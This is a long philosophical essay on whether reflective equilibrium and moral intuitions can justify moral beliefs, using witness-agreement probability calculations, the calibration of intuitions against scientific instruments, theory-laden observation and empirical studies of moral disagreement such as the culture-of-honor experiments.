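Moral judgments sometimes surprise the person who makes them. Someone who believes that we should always save the greater number may be surprised by how strongly she objects to killing the healthy man in Room 306. Her surprise shows that she didn't derive the judgment from the principle. But the judgment could still come from another part of her upbringing, so her surprise is weaker evidence of outside influence than a missing book is.

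BonJour later became a foundationalist. In 1985 he had allowed people to take for granted that they know roughly what they believe, because otherwise they could not tell whether their beliefs cohere. But they can't use coherence to justify this knowledge without already relying on it. He came to think that people's awareness of their own conscious experience provides a foundation.

Van Cleve makes a similar argument in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*. Agreement among several witnesses impresses us only because we assume they really testified. If we learned that the whole trial took place in a dream, their agreement would count for very little. Van Cleve concludes that a coherentist must either admit some foundations or say that certain facts help justify our beliefs whether or not we know about those facts.

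### Ten witnesses against Smith

The example of the witnesses comes from C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher who used it in 1946 to explain why people can trust their memories. Any single memory may be unreliable, but several that fit together can make it very likely that something happened. Lewis compared this to a trial in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. He insisted, though, that each memory or witness must have some credibility to begin with. The events in a novel can fit together perfectly without giving us any reason to think they happened.

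Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith, so the probability that Smith is guilty starts at 0.1. Suppose ten independent witnesses now accuse him. They are independent in the sense that, once we take into account whether Smith is guilty, one witness's accusation doesn't change the probability that another will accuse him.

What their agreement is worth depends on how likely each witness was to accuse Smith if he was guilty, compared with if he was innocent. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9. Each accusation multiplies them by the first of these probabilities divided by the second:

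odds after *n* accusations = (1/9) × (probability of an accusation if guilty ÷ probability of an accusation if innocent)ⁿ

Suppose each witness had a 0.5 probability of accusing Smith whether or not Smith was guilty. Each accusation would then multiply the odds of guilt by 1, so the probability of Smith's guilt would still be 0.1 after any number of accusations.

Now suppose the probability of an accusation was 0.6 if Smith was guilty and 0.4 if he was innocent. These witnesses aren't very good, but each accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5. One accusation raises the probability of guilt only to about 0.14, but five raise it to about 0.46, and ten to about 0.865.

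Agreement can therefore greatly increase credibility that already exists, but it can't create any. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued for this in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

BonJour had claimed the opposite. He thought that if enough independent witnesses agreed, we would have to conclude they were telling the truth, even if we knew each was a habitual liar. His claim is tempting because each witness could have named nine other people, and if they know nothing, it seems an extraordinary coincidence that they all chose Smith.

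Roche reports Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji's explanation of the temptation. When we imagine witnesses we know nothing about, we tend to suppose each is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. With ten suspects, that assumption makes them quite credible. A truth-teller will certainly accuse Smith if he is guilty. But if he is innocent, a liar can choose among nine innocent people and will pick him only one time in nine. A single accusation from such a witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. To have no credibility, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

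Roche suggests that Lewis and BonJour may both have been right. When BonJour described a witness as having no credibility, he may have meant that the probability of guilt is 0.5 after the witness's accusation. If it was 0.1 before, the accusation has raised it considerably.

The number of possible answers matters too. In one of van Cleve's examples, two people glimpse the last digit of a license plate. Each is right only 30 percent of the time, but if they independently report the same digit, the probability that they are right is 0.62. They are both right 9 percent of the time. They are both wrong about half the time, but they usually give different digits when that happens, so they agree on a wrong one only about 5 percent of the time.

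Many moral questions have only two answers. If two people independently judge whether an act is wrong, each is correct 60 percent of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, their agreement raises the probability that they are right only to 0.69. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they independently chose the same prison sentence for a burglar from dozens of options.

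The calculation makes Brandt's old complaint precise. We can treat a person's considered judgments like witness reports about a moral principle. If she would have been just as likely to make these judgments whether the principle was true or false, they don't change its probability, no matter how many she makes or how well they agree. If she was even slightly more likely to make them when the principle was true, many independent judgments could support it strongly. But nobody knows these probabilities, and one person's judgments are rarely independent, since the same upbringing has influenced them all.

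### Someone who thinks we must sometimes kill at random

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath asked whether a realist should be satisfied with the method. They assumed that there are moral truths not of our own making, and objected that someone could follow the method perfectly and still have no contact with those truths.

They imagined a person who starts from the considered judgment that we are morally required to kill people at random from time to time, and who is calm, confident and well informed when he makes it. If he follows the method without a mistake, he may reach reflective equilibrium and still believe that occasional random killing is required. It is very hard to accept that he would be justified in believing this.

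A defender of Daniels could say that the man has reached only a narrow equilibrium and would change his mind if he considered other moral theories and the arguments for them. Perhaps most people like him would, but the method doesn't guarantee it. An argument against random killing has to start from a judgment, such as that people have a right to life or that their suffering matters. He may say that these are important but allow for exceptions, as most of us do when we think about war. He may not hold any other belief strong enough to defeat the one he began with.

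One could also reply that he can't start there, because a judgment counts as considered only if it is reasonable to begin with, and this one isn't. This seems right, and Kelly and McGrath thought that a defensible version of the method would need a restriction like this. But then the method no longer explains what makes moral beliefs reasonable. Most of the explanation would have to come from whatever makes some starting judgments better than others, which the method takes for granted.

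The same example shows why people with different starting points need not come to agree. Scientists who begin with different opinions often do, because they observe the same results and largely agree on what those results would show. If one thinks a drug works and another doubts it, they can agree that a large trial would settle the matter. But the man who believes in random killing can agree with us about every fact, including how much the victims' families suffer. He disagrees about whether those facts count decisively against the killing, so learning more facts may not bring us closer to agreement.

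A realist can accept this failure to converge and still hold that there is a truth about random killing. The man may have started with mistaken beliefs that the method could not correct. But a realist who says this can't also say that the method is enough to lead people to the truth.

### Starting points with some credibility

Most coherentists accept that some beliefs need initial credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all influential coherentists give a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Critics often classify their theories as weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. Ted Poston, a recent defender of coherentism quoted in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, accepts that coherence can't raise a belief's probability unless the data have some initial probability.

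Weak foundationalism fits the witness calculation well, and it is the natural reply to the isolation objection for a defender of reflective equilibrium. But it raises the question of which moral judgments have this initial credibility.

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who defends a version of reflective equilibrium, proposed in 1996 that everything a person believes has some credibility. A system of beliefs must then be coherent and also reasonable in light of what the person believed at the start. Van Cleve points out that this would exclude a fairy tale, since nobody believed it to begin with. But the proposal gives some credibility to superstition and wishful thinking as well as to perception and memory. The man who believes in random killing would get some credit for his belief, and so would the man at the well.

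Huemer's principle about trusting appearances is narrower. It would exclude a belief that somebody holds only because it is comforting, but not the man's belief in random killing, if random killing really does seem right to him. Neither principle provides what the witness calculation requires, because permission to trust a judgment doesn't make people more likely to reach it when it is true.

Some philosophers have tried to protect coherentism by challenging the proof. Huemer now thinks his 1997 argument was mistaken because it wrongly defined independence and lack of credibility in witnesses. He has shown that on other definitions, agreement among such witnesses could raise the probability of what they say. He hasn't shown that it always would, and the older definitions remain standard.

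Roche's defense would be more useful to Brink. It relies on BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no idea that he is. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. His belief makes it much more likely that the president is there, so it has credibility in the sense that the calculation requires. But a coherentist can say that Norman isn't justified, because nothing else he believes supports the belief. Credibility and justification therefore differ, and a coherentist can say that people need both.

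Brink could accept this without becoming a foundationalist. He could say that we are more likely to make a moral judgment when it is true, and that we are justified in relying on our moral judgments when they also fit with our beliefs about good judgment. But he would then need a reason to believe the first claim, and coherence alone can't provide one. He would need something like Boyd's account of how human needs influence what people call good.

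### Groups and computer models

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (2021), Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed making reflective equilibrium a joint project. Researchers would survey the public about a problem, such as how a driverless car should behave in an accident. They would set aside answers that seem to come from prejudice or misunderstanding, then adjust the rest to fit with moral theories.

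This deals well with eccentrics. If a thousand people took part, the one who believed in random killing would have little influence on the result. It doesn't help when the mistake is widespread, as it would be in a survey of a society that believed in caste. A larger group amplifies whatever tendency its members have. If the ten witnesses had been more likely to accuse Smith when he was innocent, with the 0.6 and the 0.4 swapped, their agreement would have lowered the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to about 0.002. A jury that wrongly took them to be slightly reliable would have put that probability at 0.865.

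In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the method into a procedure that a computer can carry out. The model begins with a set of sentences and the logical relations between them. A simulated person starts committed to some of the sentences. The computer looks for the theory, meaning a small set of principles, that best fits these commitments, and then for the commitments that best fit the theory. It repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

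At each step the computer scores the possible choices by combining how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory covers with few principles, and how faithful the current commitments are to the original ones. The modelers choose the weight of each. The simulated person will hold on to odd convictions if faithfulness gets a lot of weight, and will give up more convictions for a neat theory if simplicity does. The modelers therefore have to make explicit a choice that philosophers who use the method usually leave vague.

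It also allows researchers to test claims about convergence. In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel ran simulations in which the procedure began from different sets of commitments. The resulting views tended to agree more than the original ones, but they were not all the same. This somewhat eases the worry that any set of beliefs could survive the method. But some increase in agreement is not surprising, because the simulated people all reason about the same sentences, with the same logical relations between them and a shared preference for simple theories.

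Greater agreement would answer the isolation objection only if it brought people closer to the truth, and the model doesn't specify which of its sentences are true. A researcher could specify this and count how often the procedure reached the true ones. But she would first have to decide how likely the simulated people were to start with true commitments, and nobody knows how likely that is for real people.

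## The 1990s onwards: whether ethics can check its observations as science does

Simulations of reflective equilibrium can show that people's views move closer together, but not that they move closer to the truth. In science, observations have often forced people to give up theories they liked, even though science might seem open to the same worry. Scientists use theories to interpret their observations and then cite those observations in support of theories, which could seem circular. Philosophers have tried to explain how observations can still overturn theories, and some have concluded that moral intuitions lack the checks that make this possible.

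### Neptune, blood platelets and two equal lines

An observation can depend on theory without depending on the theory it is used to test, as Kosso (1998) points out in *Observation*. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted from Newton's theory of gravity and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In both searches the astronomers relied on the theory of light behind their telescopes. That theory did not imply that either planet existed, so they could find Neptune and fail to find Vulcan.

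An instrument may still show features that aren't there. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed small dots that biologists see in blood platelets with an electron microscope. The dots also appear under a fluorescence microscope, which instead detects light from a dye. It would be a strange coincidence if two unrelated physical processes created the same false dots in the same places. Hacking also described tiny grids with labeled squares, which manufacturers make by drawing a large grid and shrinking it photographically. Biologists know what was drawn, so they can check that the microscope shows it correctly.

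Neither safeguard requires observations to be free of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent philosophers of science count data from instruments as observations and accept that theory helps produce them.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, thought human perception was more independent of theory than Hanson and Kuhn had suggested. *Observation Reconsidered* (Fodor 1984) uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are equally long, but one has ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other has reversed arrowheads. The line with reversed arrowheads looks longer, even after you have measured both. The usual explanation is that the brain interprets the two figures as corners at different distances. Fodor accepted that perception involves this kind of inference, but argued that the inference can't draw on everything the perceiver knows.

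Fodor was arguing against Paul Churchland, who thought children could learn to perceive the world in terms of modern physics. On a beach at dusk, they would feel molecules losing energy, where we feel things getting cooler. Fodor expected these children to perceive much the same as everybody else and just know more about it. If Fodor was right, observation can settle disputes between people who agree about very little, because they don't need to find shared premises first.

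Fodor mentioned, however, that children are less susceptible to the illusion than adults, apparently because they have seen fewer edges and corners. So years of experience may change how things look even though a new belief does not. Training also seems to change what radiologists notice in an X-ray. In *Theory-ladenness*, Votsis (2018) discusses experiments that would push people with different theories to rely only on what they see, and then check whether they report the same thing.

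### Galileo's telescope

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, accepted that moral philosophers and scientists follow the same procedure, and thought that reflective equilibrium got whatever authority it had from this resemblance. But he argued that philosophers, unlike scientists, cannot calibrate the sources of their data.

Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out the argument. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point it at something whose size and shape people already knew. To test intuitions the same way, we would need correct answers that didn't come from intuition, including that of experts, or from any other source that needs calibrating. Cases on which everybody already agrees wouldn't help, because nobody could fail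 the test.

Cummins could think of only one other source of answers, a well-developed theory of the subject that we had reason to accept on other grounds. But anyone with such a theory of right and wrong could use it to find out whether the doctor may kill the healthy man in Room 306, and would no longer need an intuition. Cummins concluded that we can calibrate intuitions only when we have no use for them. He suspected that intuitions come from theories people hold without realizing it, and that these theories are probably inaccurate.

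The last step is too quick, because people can know some of the answers without knowing them all. They can mark a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and then use it to measure temperatures in between. Galileo was in a similar position. The philosopher Edouard Machery notes that people had tested the telescope on objects such as towers but never on the mountains of the Moon, and that opponents like Martin Horky used this against Galileo. Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, in *Intuition & Calibration*, therefore think it may one day be possible to calibrate intuitions, perhaps by testing them where answers are available and extrapolating to where they aren't. They see no good way to do it at present. Irikefe thinks philosophers can already do it.

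It is hard to find even a few answers in ethics that don't rest on intuition. Nobody seriously doubts that it is wrong to torture people for fun, but people seem to know this because they find it obvious. A test of such cases could still identify someone who believes in random killing, much as an eye chart identifies someone who needs glasses. But like a survey of the public, it could not reveal a mistake that nearly everyone shared.

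Irikefe's main reply is that eyesight doesn't meet Cummins's standard either. An ophthalmologist tests your vision with a chart that she reads with her own eyes. Somebody else may have tested hers, but eventually we reach a person whose eyes nobody has tested, and we don't conclude that vision is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition makes the point more generally. We can't show that perception or memory is reliable without relying on perception or memory, so if circular support were never acceptable, we would have to give up those sources too. Some circular defenses are still worthless, according to the entry, such as consulting a crystal ball about whether to trust crystal balls.

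Eyesight, unlike the crystal ball, has a track record, which Daniels's comparison left out. Part of that record comes from checking sight against touch, and Brian Weatherson points out that it is hard to divide intuitions into kinds that could check each other in this way. Irikefe answers that checking sight against touch only tests one uncalibrated source against another, like checking a platinum thermometer against a mercury one that nobody has checked.

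Physicists once had to do something very similar. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes how Victor Regnault compared thermometers in the 1840s without a trusted standard. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers. Their agreement is evidence for the same reason as in the trial of Smith, provided that each instrument has some credibility and could have given a different result. Irikefe is right that eyesight has no fully independent check, but wrong to treat agreement between the senses as worthless.

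People also learn that their eyes have misled them when they bump into things. Avner Baz points out that someone with a mistaken intuition about an imaginary case risks nothing worse than disagreement with other philosophers. Irikefe replies that contact with reality often fails to correct people. In a survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, 15 percent of Donald Trump's voters said that a photograph of his half-empty inauguration showed more people than one of a packed inauguration for Barack Obama, compared with 3 percent of nonvoters. This is good evidence that loyalty can override what people see, or at least affect what they will admit to seeing. But researchers could tell that these people were wrong because anyone can compare the crowds in the photographs.

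Irikefe also cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people who would sacrifice one person to save several tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account. The correlation was modest (0.25, where 1 is perfect), but it suggests that judgments about imaginary dilemmas are connected to people's other moral attitudes. However, the researchers measured both with questionnaires, and a person's answers can be consistent without being correct.

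Defenders of intuition might do better to return to the comparison with mathematics. As Clarke-Doane describes in *Moral Epistemology* (2014), set theorists don't find all their axioms self-evident. They accept some because those axioms lead to other results that seem plausible, which is close to reflective equilibrium. Set theorists who have views about which axioms are true also disagree sharply. Anyone who says that uncalibrated intuitions are useless must therefore explain why mathematicians may rely on theirs. But a realist who makes this argument is no longer claiming that intuitions are like observations.

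### Does Zenobia keep her promise?

Sturgeon and Brink thought people could test moral beliefs in combination. They drew on the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who had argued early in the twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. For example, when Newton's theory failed to predict the path of Uranus, astronomers could keep the theory by proposing an undiscovered planet, but they then had to look for it.

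*A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism* (Yasenchuk 1995) examines whether this works for ethics. In one of Brink's examples, we test the principle that good people keep their promises even at great personal cost. We assume that Zenobia is a good person and predict that she will keep a costly promise to Zelda. If she breaks it, we have to give up either the principle or the assumption that she is good. To reject the principle, we need reasons to think she is good that have nothing to do with keeping promises. These are easy to find, since we may know that she is kind and generous.

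Suppose we want to test the principle that wrong acts cause resentment. To predict that the tenant will resent her landlord for evicting her the week she gave birth, we must also assume that the eviction was wrong. If she feels no resentment, we could reject either the principle or that assumption. The assumption can't help us test the principle if our only reason for it is that people usually resent such treatment. If our reason is the danger to her and the baby, the assumption doesn't depend on the principle, but it does depend on another moral belief, that people shouldn't put a mother and baby in danger for the sake of rent. Testing that belief would take further moral assumptions. Assumptions in astronomy also depend on other theories, but people who doubted Newton's theory could still see Neptune.

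Yasenchuk finds a more specific problem for moral theories with a single basic principle. Sturgeon had proposed testing the utilitarian principle that an act is wrong just when some alternative would have produced a better balance of pleasure over pain. If we add that deliberate killing is always wrong, the principle implies that deliberate killing always produces a worse balance than some alternative, and we can at least look for counterexamples. But a utilitarian who thinks the balance of pleasure and pain is all that makes acts wrong has no reason apart from that balance to believe that killing is always wrong, and so can't use that belief to test the theory. Chemists testing whether water expands when it freezes don't have this problem, because they can identify water by its other properties.

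The utilitarian could rely on a considered judgment that killing is wrong, without deriving it from any theory. Brink's view allows this, and it would make the test independent. But the test would then be only as good as considered judgments are, and we would still need to ask how anyone could calibrate them.

Another difficulty is that a successful prediction may have a non-moral explanation. Yasenchuk points out that Zenobia may keep her promise simply because of how her parents raised her. Similarly, the tenant's resentment fits the principle that wrong acts cause resentment, but it fits equally well with people resenting whatever they believe to be wrong. To distinguish these explanations, we would need a wrong act that nobody involved believed to be wrong. For example, we might study whether women who accept that their caste should keep them away from a well still resent being kept away.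 If they did, that would be some evidence that an act's wrongness can affect people who don't believe the act is wrong, though thirst might also explain their resentment. Somebody who believes in caste would also deny that the exclusion was wrong, and so would not accept that the experiment had tested the principle.

### Fish, pizza and free will

In science, two fields can check each other's conclusions. By the 1890s Lord Kelvin had calculated from the way the Earth cools that it was only 20 to 40 million years old, but many geologists thought that rocks had needed far longer to form. Each conclusion was a reason to doubt the other, and Kelvin's figure turned out to be far too low.

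Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, argues that nothing like this seems to happen between ethics and science. If marine biologists found signs that fish feel extreme pain, someone who thinks it is fine to eat fish would have a reason to reconsider. But it would be absurd for him to conclude that the biologists are probably mistaken because eating fish is fine. Barber argues that a moral conviction is no evidence at all about the biology, since it would not tip the balance even if the biological evidence were evenly divided.

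This is easy to explain if there are no moral facts or if nobody knows any. Barber, who is inclined toward realism, looks for an explanation that a realist could accept. Suppose someone about to go into town for pizza vaguely remembers hearing that the pizzeria has closed. They can't reason that the trip is sensible, so the pizzeria must be open, because their only reason to think the trip sensible was their belief that it was open. Similarly, the belief that we may eat fish depended on the assumption that doing so doesn't cause them much pain. Once that assumption is in doubt, the belief has no other support that could count against the biologists.

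The explanation works only if judgments about particular cases get all their support from moral principles together with the facts. If so, those judgments can't test the principles, because a test requires evidence that doesn't come from what we are testing. Barber concludes that realists who accept the explanation must start from principles they know in some other way. They would have to give up the idea that judgments about cases support moral theories as observations support scientific ones, and with it the coherentism of philosophers such as Brink.

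Cordes (2024), in *The playing field of empirical facts*, argues that ethics can influence empirical belief. Peter van Inwagen argues that people are morally responsible for some of what they do, so they must have free will. Cordes rejects this as a proof, but he thinks that when the empirical evidence leaves us in doubt, and other things are equal, we may have a reason to prefer the description of the world that makes our moral beliefs more consistent. Barber rules out this kind of tie-breaking.

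Cordes's conclusion is natural for a coherentist, who puts moral and empirical beliefs in the same set. But in the fish case it seems to permit wishful thinking. It seems more respectable in the free will case, but perhaps only because our confidence that people are responsible comes partly from watching them deliberate and change their minds, which is ordinary evidence. Barber makes a similar point about psychologists who doubt that anyone has a stable character. A hunch that some people never mislead others is evidence against their view, but judging such people admirable adds no further evidence.

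Moral claims can still tell us about nonmoral facts. If a friend you trust tells you that your neighbor did something terrible to his dog, you will reasonably infer that the dog got hurt. Your friend's judgment is informative because she knows what happened. Barber allows for this, saying that if God convincingly told someone that eating fish was permissible, that would be evidence against the biologists. But people have no way to tell that an act is permissible without first finding out the facts that make it so.

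This lack may be less damaging than Barber believes. The intuition about Room 306 is about what the doctor may do if the facts are as Harman describes them. A conditional judgment like this could have independent support without conflicting with any scientific finding. The conviction that we shouldn't cause severe pain for the sake of a pleasant meal is compatible with anything biologists might discover about fish. Barber considers the related suggestion that only judgments about imaginary cases have independent support, and replies that we use the same capacities to judge real cases. But even someone who witnesses a real killing may rely on her eyes for the facts, and on intuition only for the judgment that a killing like this is wrong. We could then use intuitions to test moral principles without gaining any reason to reject a scientific finding. Intuitions would be less like the physicist's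 thought about the proton, from which we learn what is in the cloud chamber.

### Seeing that it is wrong

Some philosophers think people can literally perceive that an act is wrong. Sarah McGrath argued in 2004 that if we have any moral knowledge, we get some of it by perception, just as we can see that a kettle has boiled. Robert Audi defended a similar view in *Moral Perception* (2013). We can see that a man is angry by seeing his flushed face and clenched fists, although anger has no color or shape. Audi thinks we can see the wrongness of an act in much the same way, by seeing the features that make it wrong.

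In *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), Väyrynen offers a simpler account. Someone who comes round the corner sees the fire and the cat's agony. Because of her moral beliefs and training, she then moves to the thought "that's wrong" so quickly that she doesn't notice the step. On this account the experience seems immediate, but wrongness isn't part of what she sees.

Barber's argument gives Väyrynen some support. When physicists deny that a stick in water is bent, they also explain why it looks bent. If the passer-by learns that the cat was a realistic toy, her mistake about the cat is enough to explain why the act seemed wrong. We would expect this if she had inferred the wrongness from what she thought was happening. The argument isn't conclusive, because people may feel horrified by a cruel scene in a film even though they know that nobody is being hurt, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion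 persists when people know about it. Audi and his critics disagree about whether horror is a way of perceiving wrongness.

Even if Audi is right, we still need a reason to trust what people see. The man at the well might say that he simply sees the woman polluting it. A radiologist may see a tumor or infer very quickly that there is one, and in either case a biopsy can show whether she was right.

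### Which of these checks ethics has

Moral judgments depend partly on ordinary facts, which researchers can check with all the safeguards of science. They can ask the tenant whether she was frightened, and biologists can repeat their experiments on fish. If Boyd was right that goodness consists in the satisfaction of human needs, these methods apply to much of ethics, but they can't show by themselves that he was right.

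Ethics also has some protection against people seeing only what their theories predict. A convinced utilitarian may still feel that it is wrong to kill the healthy man, just as the two lines still look unequal after we learn that they are equal. Her theory evidently didn't produce the feeling. But a perception can resist our beliefs and still be false, as it is with the lines. We can detect that mistake with a ruler, and so far nobody has an equivalent for judgments about which facts matter morally.

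The closest equivalent in ethics to Hacking's two microscopes would be people whose moral training had little in common. If they reached the same verdict, a shared upbringing would be less likely to explain their agreement. This check is only partly available, because most moral traditions have influenced each other and all humans share an evolutionary history. Its value also depends on how often people from different traditions agree once they have the same facts.

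## 1996 onwards: field studies of persistent moral disagreement

If moral intuitions were like instrument readings, we might expect careful people who have the same facts to agree more often than they do. Two people reading the same thermometer will nearly always report the same temperature, and if they don't, they can look again. But they may disagree about what a bystander should do in a story about a runaway trolley, and hearing the story again rarely helps.

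### Mackie on monogamy

J. L. Mackie, whom Brink was answering in 1984, gave the best-known modern version of this argument in 1977. He started from the differences in moral codes between societies, between periods, and between classes within one society. Mackie thought scientists disagree because they propose explanations without enough evidence, but he found it hard to believe that moral disagreement arises in the same way. He said people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they approve of it. He concluded that "ways of life" explain the variation better than the idea that most societies perceive objective values very badly.

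Philosophers often present this as an inference to the best explanation, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mackie's "Moral Skepticism"* (2019) does. Moral disagreement is widespread, the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts, and so we have reason to believe there are none. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. People might approve of monogamy only because they grew up with it, and monogamy might still be right. Mackie's explanation shows only that we don't need moral facts to explain the disagreement. That gives some support to Harman, who thought we don't need them to explain anybody's moral judgments. It also weakens the case of realists who cite growing agreement, for instance about slavery, as a sign of moral facts, because changes in how people live might explain the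 agreement too.

Mackie considered the reply that all societies share some basic principles and apply them to different circumstances. For example, a concern for everyone's welfare might favor polygamy in a society that has lost many of its men in war and monogamy elsewhere. He thought this answered only part of the argument, because people often condemn something immediately, without applying a principle. These immediate responses are the intuitions that philosophers compare with observations, so disagreement about them weakens the comparison most.

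### How realists explain disagreement

Boyd and Brink replied that we should expect a good deal of moral disagreement even if there are moral facts. One reason is that people disagree about nonmoral facts. Two people may differ over the death penalty because only one of them believes it deters murder. Boyd thought that if people agreed on all nonmoral questions, including whether there is a God, almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues would disappear. Brink argued, according to Pomona College's summary, that moral disputes are hard to resolve because facts about human flourishing are hard to establish. Researchers can test this reply, at least roughly, by finding people who agree about the nonmoral facts and asking whether they still disagree morally.

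People also resist moral views that would condemn how they live. A landlord, for example, has a motive to believe that high rents are fair. Boyd blamed class interests like this one for distorting moral inquiry. Such motives help explain why people disagree more about ethics than about chemistry, where most of them have nothing to lose. They don't explain disagreement about trolley problems, in which nobody has a stake.

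Boyd added that moral traditions can start from different places. One may have begun with an understanding of loyalty and the care of the old and another with an understanding of personal freedom, and each may have lived through different social changes since. He accepted that two such traditions might come to disagree so much that they could not settle the matter with the methods they now share, though there could still be an answer that either would eventually find. This is believable, but it means that almost no amount of lasting disagreement between cultures would count for much against Boyd's realism.

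Finally, some moral questions may have no determinate answer, as Boyd's comparison of goodness with health implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to relying on this reply. If a question had no determinate answer, competent people who had thought about it for years should notice this and stop being confident, yet many of the questions that divide them most sharply don't look especially vague to either side.

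Brink also blamed a lack of systematic reflection. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, similarly argued that people have pursued moral philosophy without religion for too short a time to draw conclusions from philosophers' failure to agree.

### Disagreement as a reason to doubt the explanation

Boyd distinguished two arguments from disagreement. In the one he called external, critics challenge realists to explain why people have held such different moral views throughout history. A realist may rely on a moral theory to answer, just as a historian may rely on modern astronomy to explain why people once believed that the Sun goes around the Earth.

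The internal argument uses a realist's own standards of evidence to challenge this explanation. When any subject has several serious rival theories, there is reason to be less confident in each of them. A realist who says that slaveholders went wrong because they misjudged human needs is relying on a theory of what goodness is, and equally well-informed philosophers accept other theories. By her own standards, then, she may have little evidence for that theory. Unlike the external argument, this one concerns only theories that are plausible today, so she does not have to explain the divine right of kings.

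Boyd expected plausible theories about past moral mistakes to agree, and his answer relied on this. He even thought that disagreement about the theories themselves came from disagreement about nonmoral facts. He argued for this philosophically, but it is partly a claim about what people would think if they had the same information.

### An insult in a Michigan corridor

Richard Brandt, the critic of reflective equilibrium, had looked for evidence of this kind among the Hopi of Arizona. He reported in 1954 that Hopi children played roughly with captive birds, which often died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that Hopi and white Americans differed in some of their basic moral attitudes, though Michele Moody-Adams has since criticized the study.

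The evidence that philosophers now discuss most comes from *Culture of Honor* (1996), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen tried to explain why white men in the American South killed more often than those in the North. The difference was in killings that grew out of arguments, not in those committed during robberies and other crimes. Nisbett and Cohen pointed out that many settlers in the South were descended from herders in Scotland and elsewhere. Thieves can take a herd much more easily than a field, so a herder benefits from a reputation for violent retaliation.

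In one of their experiments, male students at the University of Michigan walked down a corridor, where a man working for the researchers bumped into them and called them a rude name. Observers judged that 85 percent of the southerners were more angry than amused, compared with 35 percent of the northerners. In another, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 percent in insulted southerners, 33 percent in insulted northerners, and about 40 percent in students who were not insulted.

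A southerner could get angrier at an insult without thinking that anger justifies violence. A further study, by Cohen and Nisbett, came closer to measuring moral judgment. They sent employers around the country letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant instead confessed to stealing cars, the replies did not differ in this way.

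John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that this disagreement would probably persist even in ideal conditions, because neither side seems to be ignorant of the facts or reasoning badly. But the employers may have disagreed about some facts. A southern employer might think a man who ignores such an insult will be insulted again, and that may be true where most people share the code of honor. The letters don't show whether a southern employer who thought walking away was safe would still have sympathized with the killer.

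They also don't show what the employers would have thought after a serious attempt to reach reflective equilibrium, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Simon Fitzpatrick. But philosophers disagree about what counts as a competent attempt. If a realist can always say that people haven't reflected enough, the realist will never have to accept that a disagreement is deep.

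The employers were judging a case, but they seem to have been applying a principle about when a man may defend his honor. Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, rejects Nisbett and Cohen's explanation and argues that codes of honor regulate competition for prestige. On his account, these codes are more foreign to liberal morality than Doris and Plakias supposed. But he notes that principles of honor still appeal to people and seem right in some contexts, and he takes this as evidence for pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* follows David Hume in tracing differences like this one to shared principles of human nature. Both replies make the disagreement less extreme, but neither shows whether the employers in the North or those in the South judged the killer correctly.

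### Taking the wrong bag

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, studied whether people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidents, as many psychologists had thought. They tested 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

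Each participant heard four stories, about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive. In others the person acted by accident, for example by mistaking somebody else's bag for their own, or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation, each on a five-point scale.

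Across the ten societies as a whole, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about five times as high when there was intent or a motive. The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent or a motive made no significant difference overall among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The societies varied most in their judgments of theft and least in their judgments of food taboos, for which intent mattered little anywhere.

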